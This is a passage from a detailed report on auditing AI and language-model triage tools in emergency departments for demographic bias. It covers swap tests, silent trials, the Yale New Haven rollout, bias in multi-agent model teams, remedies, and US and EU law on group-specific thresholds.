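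In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 352 real emergency visits by children and 245 practice cases. They added one phrase at a time to the case descriptions and told the models to ignore anything that did not affect clinical urgency. They analysed ambulance arrival with advance warning, a recent hospital stay and fear of violence at home separately, because these can matter medically. They dropped one model because it gave the same answer in all five repeat runs for only 3.7% of cases.

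Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers had trained further on triage cases, had the lowest flip rate across all the details, at 5.3%. Without that training, its flip rate was 16.0%. The trained model still raised the urgency every time the researchers added an active seizure to a child's case, so it was not simply ignoring new information. Larger models and models built for medicine were not reliably better, and two had flip rates of about 41%. Their exact ranking is doubtful because the paper gives one medical model a flip rate of 72% for race and language but a far lower one for all details together, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

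These flip rates compare a case that has an added phrase with one that has none, so they partly measure the effect of adding anything at all. With the untrained Qwen model, stating that the patient spoke English changed 19% of levels. It is more informative to compare two phrases with each other:

| Phrase added (untrained Qwen model) | Made less urgent | Made more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
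| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |

The difference between the Black and white labels is small. The language difference is larger and favours families who need an interpreter, whereas the studies of children's triage found the reverse among nurses. Labelling patients as homeless also tended to raise their urgency ratings, with increases in 15.6% of cases.

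Arrival time affected even the trained model's ratings. The model lowered the urgency of 10.5% of children when the researchers added that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5% for a weekday. If parents in one community can't leave work during the day, their children would be undertriaged more often, even though their records don't mention that community.

### Why findings on race differ

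Some tests find that models treat Black patients as more urgent or in more pain. The largest is by Omar and colleagues (2025), who ran nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, and collected 1.7 million answers. According to Aljohani and colleagues' summary, recommendations varied by race, housing, income, and sexual orientation or gender identity without medical justification. The models directed patients labelled as Black to urgent care more often.

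Young and Matthews found much smaller effects. They tested 17 models on pain cases and made 1,386 comparisons between a white man and patients of other races or the other sex. None was significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant within a single model's results, and all six favoured Black patients, by up to 0.17 points on a ten-point pain scale or about 10 percentage points in offers of opioids. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found biases that depended on combinations of sex and race, which a test of race alone can miss.

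Studies of nurses mostly find the opposite, including those of the Boston adult records and Kaiser Permanente. The two kinds of study measure different things. A swap test changes one word in a finished record. A nurse may already have asked a Black patient fewer questions, doubted their pain or left out a symptom. The effects on the record remain after the swap and are the same in both versions, so the test does not detect them.

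The closest human equivalent is the experiment in which nurses watched actors of different races play the same patient. Its results pointed towards more undertriage of Black patients but were also compatible with no difference. So when researchers test nurses in roughly the way they test models, the evidence of bias against Black patients is weaker than in hospital records, and nurses differ less clearly from models.

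Models may also respond cautiously to an explicit racial label because developers train them to be careful about race. If this caution fully explained the advantage for Black patients, the advantage should disappear when only a name suggests the patient's race. Young and Matthews tested this and found that one DeepSeek model rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than white men's with a label and 0.14 points higher with a name, though the second difference was not significant after correction. A model may also have learned that some serious conditions are more common among Black patients, which would lead it to rate their cases as more urgent whether or not those conditions are relevant.

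The choice of names can create a difference by itself. In Young and Matthews' first study, one of the four models rated patients of every other group as being in slightly more pain than white men. Nearly all of this difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. When patients of the other groups were compared only with the second name, Todd Walsh, the average difference was 0.01 points. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker might have mistaken the effect of one name for racial bias.

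The form of the question also affects the results. Young and Matthews cite an experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage in which asking models to rank people instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing their names did. The models Jarrett tested chose between two patients, while those in *EQUITRIAGE* assigned each patient a triage level, so the two studies could get different results even from the same model with the same bias.

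### Whether a changed word is a changed patient

Critics can object that changing a patient's stated sex or race does not produce a realistic patient, because sex and race also affect which illnesses people get, how they describe them, what care they have had and what staff write down. If an auditor changes "male" to "female" in the record of a man with crushing chest pain, the new record describes a woman with a heart attack typical of men. The test then leaves out women whose heart attacks begin with nausea and fatigue, the patients a model is most likely to miss.

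This objection is right about what the test leaves out. A model could have a flip rate of zero and still miss far more heart attacks in women than in men because it handles women's usual symptoms badly. Only error rates in real patients can show that. Some flips are also correct, as ectopic pregnancy shows. But correct flips can't explain the results for abdominal pain in *EQUITRIAGE*. Being female should sometimes have made those patients more urgent, yet DeepSeek's flips went against women by 2.4 to 1.

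The test still answers the narrower question of whether the model treats two otherwise identical records differently because of a word. If the model rates a chest pain case as less urgent when the auditor changes the patient from a man to a woman, a difference in symptoms cannot explain it, because the symptoms are the same. A comparison of real patients can rarely rule out such explanations. The result is also relevant to the law on disparate treatment. Auditors can run the test even for a community with very few patients.

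Suppose the invented hospital adds "Haitian" to 1,000 cases and finds no shift in either direction. This is good evidence that the word itself does little harm, but the test doesn't cover a Haitian patient whose description of chest pain is interpreted as "feels unwell". To study that, the auditor could work with people in the community to change the words the patient uses, then check whether the model still recognises the heart attack.

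### Reliance on one Boston hospital

Much of this evidence comes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. *EQUITRIAGE* and Zhang's study used only its records, Jarrett and colleagues used them for one of two sites, and the study on detecting stigmatizing language used sentences from its emergency department. The French study and the paediatric audit are the main exceptions. Several of the studies of error rates in earlier sections also used the Boston records, so their agreement with these tests is weaker evidence than agreement across different hospitals would be.

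*EQUITRIAGE* argues that this matters less for a swap test because each case serves as its own comparison. That protects the test from differences between groups of patients in Boston, but the results still depend on which cases it includes. DeepSeek's flips went against women by 9 to 1 for chest pain and by 1.45 to 1 for psychiatric complaints, so a hospital with a different mix of patients would get a different overall ratio. The researchers also oversampled level 1 cases, which made up 16.8% of the sample but 5.9% of the department's visits. Their summaries were tidier than many triage notes, which may contain abbreviations, spelling mistakes and unfinished sentences.

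A hospital can repeat the test on its own notes at modest cost. With 1,000 pairs and a flip rate of 12%, about 120 pairs will flip. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a bias if the flips go against one group by about 1.7 to 1 or more, so 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect a bias as large as DeepSeek's. Detecting a bias as small as Gemini's would take about 3,200 pairs.

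## Testing the tool together with the staff and systems around it

Patients can still get unequal care even when a tool passes all the tests described so far, because its recommendations affect care only when someone acts on them. Nurses may accept the tool's advice for some patients and override it for others. An interpreter may be unavailable, or an alert may reach one ward later than another.

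### How a fair tool can lead to unequal care

In a hypothetical example, a tool flags 80 of every 100 critically ill patients in each of two groups, so its sensitivity is the same for both.

| Per 100 critically ill patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends level 1 or 2 | 80 | 80 |
| Nurse accepts that recommendation | 76 | 64 |
| Nurse raises a patient the tool missed | 10 | 5 |
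| Final level is 1 or 2 | 86 | 69 |
| Physician sees the patient in time | 77 | 52 |

Nurses override 4 correct flags in group A and 16 in group B, and they catch fewer of the tool's misses in group B. By the end of triage, the groups differ by 17 percentage points. Group B's patients then wait longer than group A's at the same triage level, and the gap in timely care reaches 25 points.

*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, a study of 249,829 visits to seven hospitals, found that Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent triage levels than white patients. Physicians then evaluated them more intensively than white patients with the same chief symptoms. Nurses could plausibly apply the same judgement when deciding whether to trust a tool, and would then reject its correct warnings more often for these patients. The opposite habit, automation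 bias, is accepting software's advice too readily, which lets the tool's own errors through. Alamoudi and colleagues list it among the safety risks of AI triage.

Interpreters affect the information entered into the tool as well as what happens afterwards. If an interpreter arrives 40 minutes after triage and learns that "feels unwell" meant chest pain, the correction helps only if someone enters it and runs the tool again. Staff may also see alerts sooner on some wards than on others. A hospital might send sepsis alerts to nurses' phones on one ward and to a shared computer on another. If most patients on the second ward are over 80, older patients will get slower responses to the same alert.

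### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live patients but staff do not see its output. Nurses triage as usual, while the software stores each recommendation with the time and the inputs it used. The auditor later compares the recommendation, the triage level the nurse assigned and the outcome for each patient group.

A silent trial can reveal faults that a test on old records misses, because old records include information that staff added after triage. In the TriageGO study, for example, more patients had an empty problem list at triage than at discharge. A test on the discharge records would overstate the tool's performance at triage. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) describes another emergency department model whose two reported AUCs fell from 0.91 to 0.85 and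 from 0.89 to 0.80 in prospective use.

The trial also shows how well nurses do without the tool. The Mount Sinai study of admission forecasts similarly compared the model's predictions with those nurses recorded at triage for 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted and the model identified 70.8%. Combining their predictions did not improve on the model alone. A fairness auditor would calculate both figures for each patient group and ensure that nurses could not see the model's forecasts.

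A silent trial of a few months is usually too short to measure sensitivity in a small community. The invented hospital with 36 critical Haitian cases a year would see about nine in three months. It would also have about 450 visits from the community, enough to find out whether vital signs arrive late or complaints go missing more often than for other patients. The hospital must decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger. A clinician outside the triage team could review the most serious disagreements each day, although the output could then slightly influence care during the trial.

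### Introducing the tool in stages

A silent trial cannot show how nurses respond to advice, so the hospital should next show the output to a small group of trained nurses, then to one department, and only then to the rest. For example, UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts began piloting a triage tool called KATE AI at two campuses of its medical center in February 2023, then extended it to five other emergency departments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals*.

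The hospital should check results for each patient group at every stage, because a department with interpreters on site may get good results that a department with only a telephone interpreting line cannot match. It should also decide in advance what level of undertriage would lead it to hide the tool's output from staff again.

Introducing the tool in stages can produce better evidence at little extra cost. If a health system randomly chooses which department starts first, the departments still waiting form a comparison group over the same months. A single department could instead show staff the tool's output only on randomly chosen days. Either design helps separate the tool's effect from other changes.

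### What to log

Because some records systems keep only the final triage level, the hospital should arrange for fuller logs before the first patient.

| Log | Details to keep | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Level, risk scores, software version, missing inputs, time shown | Undertriage and overtriage by the tool alone |
| Nurse's decision | Final level and time, and the nurse's own level before seeing the advice if possible | Undertriage and overtriage by the nurse and tool together |
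| Override | Whether it raised or lowered the urgency, and the reason | The share of correct advice rejected, and the share of wrong advice corrected |
| Wait | Times of arrival, triage, interpreter, alert, room and physician | Waits for patients with the same level and complaint |
| Outcome | The reference standards, return visits, and whether the patient left unseen | Serious harm and missed critical illness |

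The log should include patients who leave early. Levin and colleagues excluded 3,925 visits, or 2.2%, from their economic analysis because the patient left before staff decided whether to admit or discharge them. That may be reasonable when estimating revenue, but patients can leave because they were undertriaged.

The overall override rate is weak evidence about fairness because it doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose nurses override 20 of every 100 recommendations in each of two groups. In group A, 15 of the 20 overrides correct a mistake by the tool. In group B, only 5 do, and the other 15 replace a correct urgency level with a wrong one. The auditor therefore has to judge each override against the reference standard, and count those that raised the patient's urgency separately from those that lowered it. Comparing patients with similar complaints and predicted risks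 also helps, because nurses may have good reason to override more often in a group with unusual cases.

Asking nurses to enter a triage level before they see the tool's recommendation shows most clearly how the tool influences them. If a nurse first chooses level 2, sees a recommendation of level 3 and changes to level 3, the log records the change. Entering a level first adds a step to a busy job, so a hospital might ask for it only during sample weeks.

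A short list of reasons for overriding the tool is also useful. Saleem and colleagues describe an imaging-order tool that recorded clinicians' overrides in a structured form. For triage, the list could include "history incomplete because of language", which would show where interpreters are missing. The review also covers research across 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians found model outputs harder to interpret. So if junior nurses cover most nights, the auditor should check whether one group makes up a disproportionate share of night patients.

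### The rollout at Yale New Haven

The best-known evidence on equity in real use comes from the Yale New Haven Health System. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) compared triage there before and after the introduction of a risk score whose economic effects Levin and colleagues later studied. The model does not use race or ethnicity. Hinson told Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, that the team compares the model's accuracy between groups at every deployment and had found it equal in the Johns Hopkins system. The Yale study tested the next step, whether nurses recognise severe illness more often when they work with the tool.

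Sensitivity for high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for white patients, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. If these second-hand figures are right, the tool helped Black patients, whom nurses often undertriage, more than white patients. An auditor would also need the number of severe cases in each group. Suppose there were 300 among Black patients and 1,500 among white patients in each period, with sensitivity near 80%. The gain for Black patients would be 7.7 points, give or take 6.4. But the difference between the two gains would be 5.3 points, give or take 7.0, so the data would not show that the racial gap had narrowed.

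The rise in sensitivity does not seem to come from nurses placing more patients at urgent levels. Levin and colleagues' counts imply that nurses placed 22,769 patients at levels 1 and 2 in the 180 days before the tool's introduction and 22,721 in the 180 days after, although total visits rose by about 9%. The published totals do not show whether nurses placed more Black patients and fewer others at those levels.

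*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the rollout's broader effect on care by comparing the same two periods at three emergency departments, which adopted the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin and colleagues report that Taylor's team attributed 15.6 minutes of the 19-minute fall in the median stay to the tool after adjusting for other factors. A Becker's Hospital Review page promoting a webinar, *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, adds that time to initial care fell by 33%. These are averages for all patients, so a department could achieve them while one group's wait stayed the same.

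The same page describes the "safe reclassification" of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients. That percentage is the relative fall in the share of visits at level 3, from 48.8% to 39.7%. It does not track individual patients between levels, and it cannot show that the change was safe for each group.

### Ties to the maker and the limits of before-and-after studies

The people who evaluated the tool had a large stake in it. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology and licensed it to Radiometer, which sells it. Danaher owns both Radiometer and Beckman Coulter. In the 2025 article on equity, Hinson, Levin and Benjamin Steinhart list affiliations with Beckman Coulter, and the funding statement reports no research grant and no additional conflicts. Levin and colleagues' 2026 disclosure adds that Johns Hopkins, Levin and Hinson are entitled to royalties, that Levin and Hinson work for Danaher Diagnostics,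 and that Taylor and another Yale physician, Rohit Sangal, report research funding from Beckman Coulter.

Hospitals can also have a financial interest in the results. Levin and colleagues estimate that operating margin at the three departments rose by $12.6 million between the two periods, assuming that most of a department's costs are fixed. These interests make an independent analysis of the same logs worthwhile, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

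The design is a more serious problem. Ashour and colleagues judged Hinson's study to be at serious risk of bias, mainly because it had no control group and other things may have changed over time. The first department adopted the tool in May and the last in April, so at both, the 180 days before fell mostly in autumn and winter and the 180 days after mostly in spring and summer, when patients come with different illnesses. The rollout also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed who came to emergency departments. The training nurses received with the tool could have improved triage by itself. Adjustment can account only for differences that the hospital recorded.

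The staggered start could have reduced this problem, because departments already using the tool could have been compared with those not yet using it in the same months. A before-and-after comparison within each department does not use that information.

### How rarely deployed tools undergo equity tests

It is unusual for tools in use to have any results broken down by patient group. Saleem and colleagues' September 2026 review covered 23 studies of AI decision support in emergency departments, including tools for triage, diagnosis and patient flow. Of the 20 studies used to assess real-world use, eight evaluated a tool live or prospectively, two assessed it after implementation, and seven relied only on past data. Saleem and colleagues identify insufficient action on equity as a persistent barrier to adoption.

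It also separates three questions that hospitals tend to merge. Algorithmic fairness is about whether the model performs comparably across groups, procedural equity is about whether training, override rights and oversight are fair, and distributive equity is about which hospitals and patients get the tool. A model could have equal error rates across groups and still widen inequality if only wealthy teaching hospitals can afford it.

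Even basic information for a fairness test is often missing. Five of the 23 studies evaluated commercial models whose makers generally did not disclose the training population, so a hospital could not tell whether its own patients resembled that population. Only three of 20 studies described any plan to update or maintain the model.

Ashour and colleagues' review, published a month later, adds little independent evidence on equity. They projected fewer missed critical illnesses among some minority groups and patients with limited English, but the subgroup data they used were scarce and included Hinson's study, so the projection does not independently confirm the Yale results.

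### Bias in teams of language models

None of the 23 studies tested a generative language model in a working emergency department, so evidence on the newest systems comes from simulations. In some of these systems, several models, or several copies of one, discuss a patient before giving a single answer. Developers hope the discussion will remove individual mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) tested whether discussion also removes bias.

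The researchers took 120 cases from the Boston database, MIMIC-IV-ED, and wrote versions that differed only in the patient's race, such as "a 47-year-old Black male". Each team had five copies of one model, called agents. The agents first answered alone, then revised their answers in two rounds after seeing some of the other agents' decisions. The model, in the role of attending physician, then combined the five answers. The researchers tested five models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) in four team structures and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

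| Team structure | Whose answers each agent reads | Final gap, in ESI levels |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | All four others | 0.025 to 0.069 |
| Ring | Two neighbours | 0.019 to 0.058 |
| Chain | The agent before it | 0.039 to 0.064 |
| Hub | One central agent reads all the others, and they read only that agent | 0.025 to 0.050 |

In all 20 combinations, the team gave the Black version more urgent triage on average than the white version. Of the 60 runs, 57 showed this gap and three showed none. Hispanic and Asian versions also got more urgent levels than white ones in nearly every combination. Accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem, because the average error against the recorded triage levels of 60 cases never differed by more than 0.044 of a level between the Black and white versions.

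One case shows how discussion can entrench a bias. Three of the five agents initially chose a level one step more urgent for the Black patient than for the white patient. The other two initially chose the same level for both, but switched to the majority's level for the Black patient in the first round of discussion. The final decision was unanimous and looked reasonable on its own.

This also explains why late corrections failed. By the final step, the five triage levels the model had to combine already reflected the patient's race. Telling the model at that step to ignore race, or in a separate test removing race from the text it received, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level. Asking every agent to set aside stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. When agents had to explain their decisions in another test, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing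 decisions mentioned race.

### The cross-version audit and the ensemble remedy

The researchers recommend a cross-version audit, which applies the swap test to the whole system. The auditor runs every agent, every round and the final step on one version of the patient, repeats this for the other versions, and compares the final decisions. Each version takes 16 model calls in this design, so testing 1,000 cases in two versions would take 32,000 calls.

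Testing one model alone would have revealed the direction of the racial bias, since every model favoured the Black version before any discussion, but not the size of the gap in the final decision. The researchers also report a gap in imaging between men and women that appeared only during discussion. In all ten cases where the difference between the sexes changed in the first round, it moved towards more imaging for men. That result is exploratory and comes from one model, and the final decisions showed no gap between men and women.

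The proposed remedy is an ensemble in which the five agents receive different versions of the same patient, described as white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no stated race. The final step receives only the version without race. The system uses the same five versions whatever the patient's actual race, so changing the race label cannot systematically change the result.

The headline claim that the ensemble cuts the disparity by 67% to 94% should be read with caution. The ensemble makes one decision per patient, so there are no paired final decisions to compare. The researchers instead measured how far the agent shown a Black patient differed from the agent shown a white one after the last round, and compared this with the ordinary team's final gap. The reduction also applies only to the shared pool. In the chain, where the five views never fully mix, the difference persisted for two models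 and grew for three.

A simpler remedy is to remove race from the text before any agent sees it. This also eliminates the gap caused by the race label, and accuracy changed little in the study. The ensemble may be more useful when a note reveals race indirectly, but the auditor would then have to rewrite those clues convincingly in every version of the note, and the study did not test this.

### Small gaps in a simulated setting

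An average gap of 0.047 of a level can include larger changes for a few patients. For Qwen3 in the shared pool, the Black version got a more urgent level in 23 of 360 pairs, the white version did in 6, and both got the same level in the other 331. A patient who moves from level 3 to level 2 may go ahead of many others, who then wait longer.

The consistent direction is better evidence than the differences between team structures, although all 20 combinations used the same 120 cases and so are not independent confirmations. Before any discussion, Mistral's gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four sets of runs, even though the team structure could not yet have affected its answers. That random variation is as large as most of the differences the researchers attribute to structure.

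The simulation used short summaries from one hospital and involved no nurses, interpreters or queues. The bias it found is also the opposite of the undertriage of Black patients seen in many hospital records. The two biases would not necessarily cancel out in practice, because the patients a model rates as more urgent may not be the ones nurses would have undertriaged.

Nurses can take part in a similar test before the tool affects any patient. Researchers could repeat the experiment with filmed actors and show half of the nurses the tool's recommendation. The hospital could also deliberately make some recommendations wrong and check whether nurses catch the errors equally often across patient groups.

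## Correcting a gap and monitoring it over time

When an audit finds a gap larger than the tolerance, the hospital has to decide whether to keep the tool, restrict it or withdraw it. Suppose a US hospital uses a risk score that recommends triage levels. It requires a sensitivity of at least 80% for every group and a gap of no more than 5 percentage points between groups. Its audit finds that the tool flagged 52 of 60 urgent white patients (87%) and 28 of 40 urgent Black patients (70%), so the tool meets neither requirement.

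### Confirming the gap

If the tool were equally sensitive for both groups, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The audit also compared several other groups, which makes one such result less surprising. The auditor therefore runs the same version on records that the first audit did not use. In these records, the tool flags 209 of 240 urgent white patients (87%) and 115 of 160 urgent Black patients (72%). The gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval of 7 to 23, so even the low end exceeds the tolerance. While the auditor looks for the cause, the hospital lets nurses use the tool to raise a patient's urgency but not to lower it.

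Roy and colleagues tested how far an auditor can trust each step of this process, using simulated patients so that they knew the right answer in advance. They invented 16 prediction tasks, such as predicting sepsis or heart failure, and simulated a population of 12,000 patients three times for each task, for 48 runs in total. The models never received any of the 15 characteristics under study, such as race, income and insurance, but some clinical inputs acted as proxies for them.

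The size of a gap was a poor guide to whether a significance test would detect it. The equalized odds difference was 27 points for race and 19 points for food security. Yet the gap was significant in all 16 diseases for food security and in only 11 for race, because the smallest racial group had only about nine patients with the disease. Roy and colleagues divided each gap by its minimum detectable effect. This ratio predicted the number of significant results better than gap size alone, with a rank correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.56 (1 would mean identical rankings).

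The ratio is more useful for ranking characteristics than as a cutoff. Roy and colleagues treat any characteristic with a ratio below 1 as underpowered, which covers 12 of the 15. But ten of those 12 reached significance in at least 11 diseases, probably because the researchers calculated the detectable gap from each characteristic's smallest group alone.

### Finding the cause

The hospital's auditor checks four possible causes.

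| Possible cause | Check | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Biased label | Compare how ill Black and white patients with the same score turned out to be | At a predicted admission risk of 20%, 6% of Black patients and 4% of white patients became critically ill |
| Missing input | Complete the records and rerun the tool | The gap narrows by 2 points |
| Threshold | Recalculate the gap at higher and lower thresholds | The gap stays between 10 and 18 points |
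| Workflow | Compare when nurses enter vital signs and complaints for each group | No clear difference |

The label is the most likely cause of the gap. The developer trained the model to predict admission, and physicians seem to admit Black patients less often than equally ill white patients.

Software can also search for causes, but Roy and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong. Their diagnostic replaces suspected proxies for group membership with values typical of a better-served group, and measures how much the predictions change. It also measures whether predictions and recorded outcomes disagree more in the affected group, which could mean that the labels are unreliable. It then attributes the disparity to either the model or the labels, or reports no material disparity. The diagnostic was correct in all 144 cases where at most one cause was present and the researchers gave it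 the right inputs.

They next gave it unrelated inputs in 48 runs where the model caused the disparity. It never identified the model as the cause. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to the labels in 12, with no warning that anything was wrong. When both the model and the labels were causes, it identified only the model in 21 runs and only the labels in 27.

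The diagnostic would probably also miss the fault in this example. In the simulation, bad labels were random errors, which make outcomes hard to predict, but a label that consistently understates one group's illness can be easy to predict, as medical costs were in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. An auditor should therefore decide which inputs to examine before running such a diagnostic, publish that list with the result, and treat the result as a lead to follow up.

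### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Best suited to | Main weakness | Needs the patient's group at triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the label | A label that understates illness in one group | The hospital usually depends on the developer | No |
| Add or reweight data | A group with few cases in the training data | More data with a biased label repeats the bias | No |
| Recalibrate by group | Risks that are too low or too high for one group | The gap in error rates may not narrow | Yes |
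| Set group-specific thresholds | A model that the hospital cannot change | Legal risk, especially for race | Yes |
| Remove demographic inputs | An input with no clinical purpose | Other inputs may carry the same bias | No |

Changing the label addresses the fault in this example most directly. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the tool studied by Obermeyer and colleagues as fairer and more accurate after it was corrected.

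The choice also depends on what the hospital can change. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of opioid treatment, recommends reweighting as a simple first option when the developer can retrain the model. Reweighting makes some patients count for more during training, without changing the learning method. A developer with more technical skill can impose a limit on the error gap during training. Adjusting thresholds suits a model the hospital cannot retrain, such as one from an outside vendor.

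Recalibration and group thresholds can flag the same patients. In the earlier example, patients scored 12% but had a true risk of 20%. Recalibrating would raise their score above the 15% threshold, and lowering the threshold for their group to 12% would also flag them. But recalibration is meant to make probabilities accurate, and more accurate probabilities can either widen or narrow the gap in error rates.

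Roy and colleagues measured the equalized odds difference between insurance groups. Recalibration alone improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs, but it reduced the equalized odds difference in only 19 and increased it in 28. On average it increased the difference by 0.9 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.4, so the data show that recalibration alone is unreliable rather than harmful. Adding group-specific thresholds reduced the difference in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points to 22.

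A gap of 22 points is still more than four times the tolerance in this example. A hospital would also need each group's sensitivity to check that the thresholds had not narrowed the gap only by lowering sensitivity for the better-served group.

Some evidence on correcting gaps comes from real hospitals. Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, adjusted thresholds by race and ethnicity in an asthma model and by insurance in a readmission model. They required a gap under 5 percentage points, a loss of accuracy under 10% and a change in the number of alerts under 20%. The adjusted thresholds met all three conditions, but a method that reclassified only patients close to the threshold did not.

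Setting a separate threshold for each group can do harm if the thresholds are chosen to meet the wrong target. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses the example of diabetes screening, where testing is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%, which is about 85% of people. If a clinic screens the riskiest 85% of each racial group, some people in higher-risk groups miss a test they need, and some in lower-risk groups get one that isn't worth having. Using a triage tool to flag equal shares of every group would be the same mistake.

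Removing a demographic input can also widen a gap. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* sets out the hypothesis that removing race can make a model underestimate minority patients' risk even more. If physicians have recorded fewer of Black patients' illnesses, for instance, a model that uses race can partly compensate for the missing records. The tool in this example never used race, so there is no race input to remove.

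### Correcting for combinations of race and gender

Lett and colleagues tested two remedies on models that predict hospital admission, using 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess and 22,222 to Boston Children's Hospital. The first, multicalibration, adjusts a trained model's predictions to bring predicted and observed risk within 1 percentage point of each other in every group and risk band. The second is the training method described earlier, which targets the false-negative rate in the worst-served group.

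The researchers applied each remedy to race, ethnicity and gender separately, and then to combinations such as Asian men. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each time training on a random half of the data and testing on the rest.

| Average across combined groups | No correction | Characteristics corrected separately | Combinations corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 8.3 points | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
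| Calibration error, children | 11.1 points | 8.6 points | 8.0 points |
| False-negative rate, adults | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

At the children's hospital, correcting for combinations reduced the average false-negative rate from 10.8% to 10.2%. AUC changed by no more than 0.01 in any comparison. The children's model lost some positive predictive value, but mainly at thresholds so high that it flagged few patients.

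These are modest gains. Calibration errors of 6.5 and 8.0 points on new patients are far above the 1-point target, although measured error tends to look larger in small groups. Large differences between groups also remained. After correction, the adult model still missed 20.6% of admitted American Indian or Alaska Native men (interval 14.1% to 27.1%) and 15.3% of admitted white women.

Neither remedy would fix the fault in the example, because both only make a model agree more evenly with physicians' admission decisions.

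### Whether group-specific thresholds are lawful

Suppose the hospital keeps the old model and its 15% threshold for white patients but lowers the threshold to 10% for Black patients. A Black patient who scores 12% then moves up the queue, while a white patient with the same score waits. This looks like disparate treatment under US law. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that the ban on disparate treatment covers discrimination based on statistics as well as on prejudice, so the hospital cannot defend the practice just by showing that the groups differ on average.

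Opponents of group thresholds can point to several Supreme Court decisions. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) likens such thresholds to a university's practice of adding points to minority applicants' scores, which the Court struck down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). In 2023 the Court also ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) infers from recent admissions rulings that an algorithm favouring a disadvantaged group would probably be illegal in the US.

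The current administration takes a similar view. When HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI in July 2026, its civil rights director said the department would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

Defenders of separate thresholds for Black and white patients can reply that the same score does not always mean the same risk. If Black patients who score 10% have a true risk of 15%, and white patients' scores are accurate, then thresholds of 10% for Black patients and 15% for white patients prioritize both groups at the same true risk. A single threshold would make some Black patients wait at a level of risk that moves white patients up.

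A hospital can answer the objection to group thresholds by saying that they correct an error in the scores, but only if it has measured that error. If the scores are already calibrated and the hospital lowers one group's threshold just to equalise sensitivity, two patients with the same true risk get different treatment because of race. The objection is then much harder to answer.

Besides imposing a duty to mitigate, Section 1557's regulations let hospitals take "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome conditions that have limited a group's participation in care, according to the eCFR. Neither provision specifies whether a race-based threshold is itself discriminatory.

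Employment law suggests another defence. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) discusses *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out a promotion test because its results differed by race. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to disparate-impact liability. By analogy, a hospital with such evidence might be able to justify a race-conscious correction. But the July 2026 rule weakened this defence by removing the Title VI liability that a hospital could have cited.

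Recalibrating by race carries the same legal risk as separate thresholds, because it also uses the patient's race to change the result. Retraining may not avoid this risk completely. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) argues that a model trained to satisfy a fairness constraint can amount to disparate treatment if it infers people's group and treats them differently because of it, even when group is not an input. Its analysis covered models that read photographs, in which race and sex are often visible, so it applies less clearly to vital signs. A new label chosen for clinical reasons is easier to defend, because the same rule applies to every patient.

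The law allows more differences in treatment based on other characteristics. Clinicians already use different normal pulse rates for infants and adults. The regulation can require hospitals to treat disabled patients differently, since hospitals must make reasonable modifications where necessary to avoid discrimination.

*Laypeople's Attitudes* suggests that algorithms favouring a disadvantaged group may be easier to justify in the EU. The Race Equality Directive lets member states adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, and the UK's Equality Act allows proportionate positive action. But hospitals need to know each patient's ethnicity at triage to apply group thresholds, and Article 4a of the AI Act requires them to delete such data once they have corrected the bias. In any country, a threshold based on race also fails if clerks record race after triage or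 record it wrongly.

The US cases concern university admissions and promotions, so nobody can be sure how a court would rule on triage. The hospital would be unwise to start with race-specific thresholds when other remedies are available.

### Retesting and deciding

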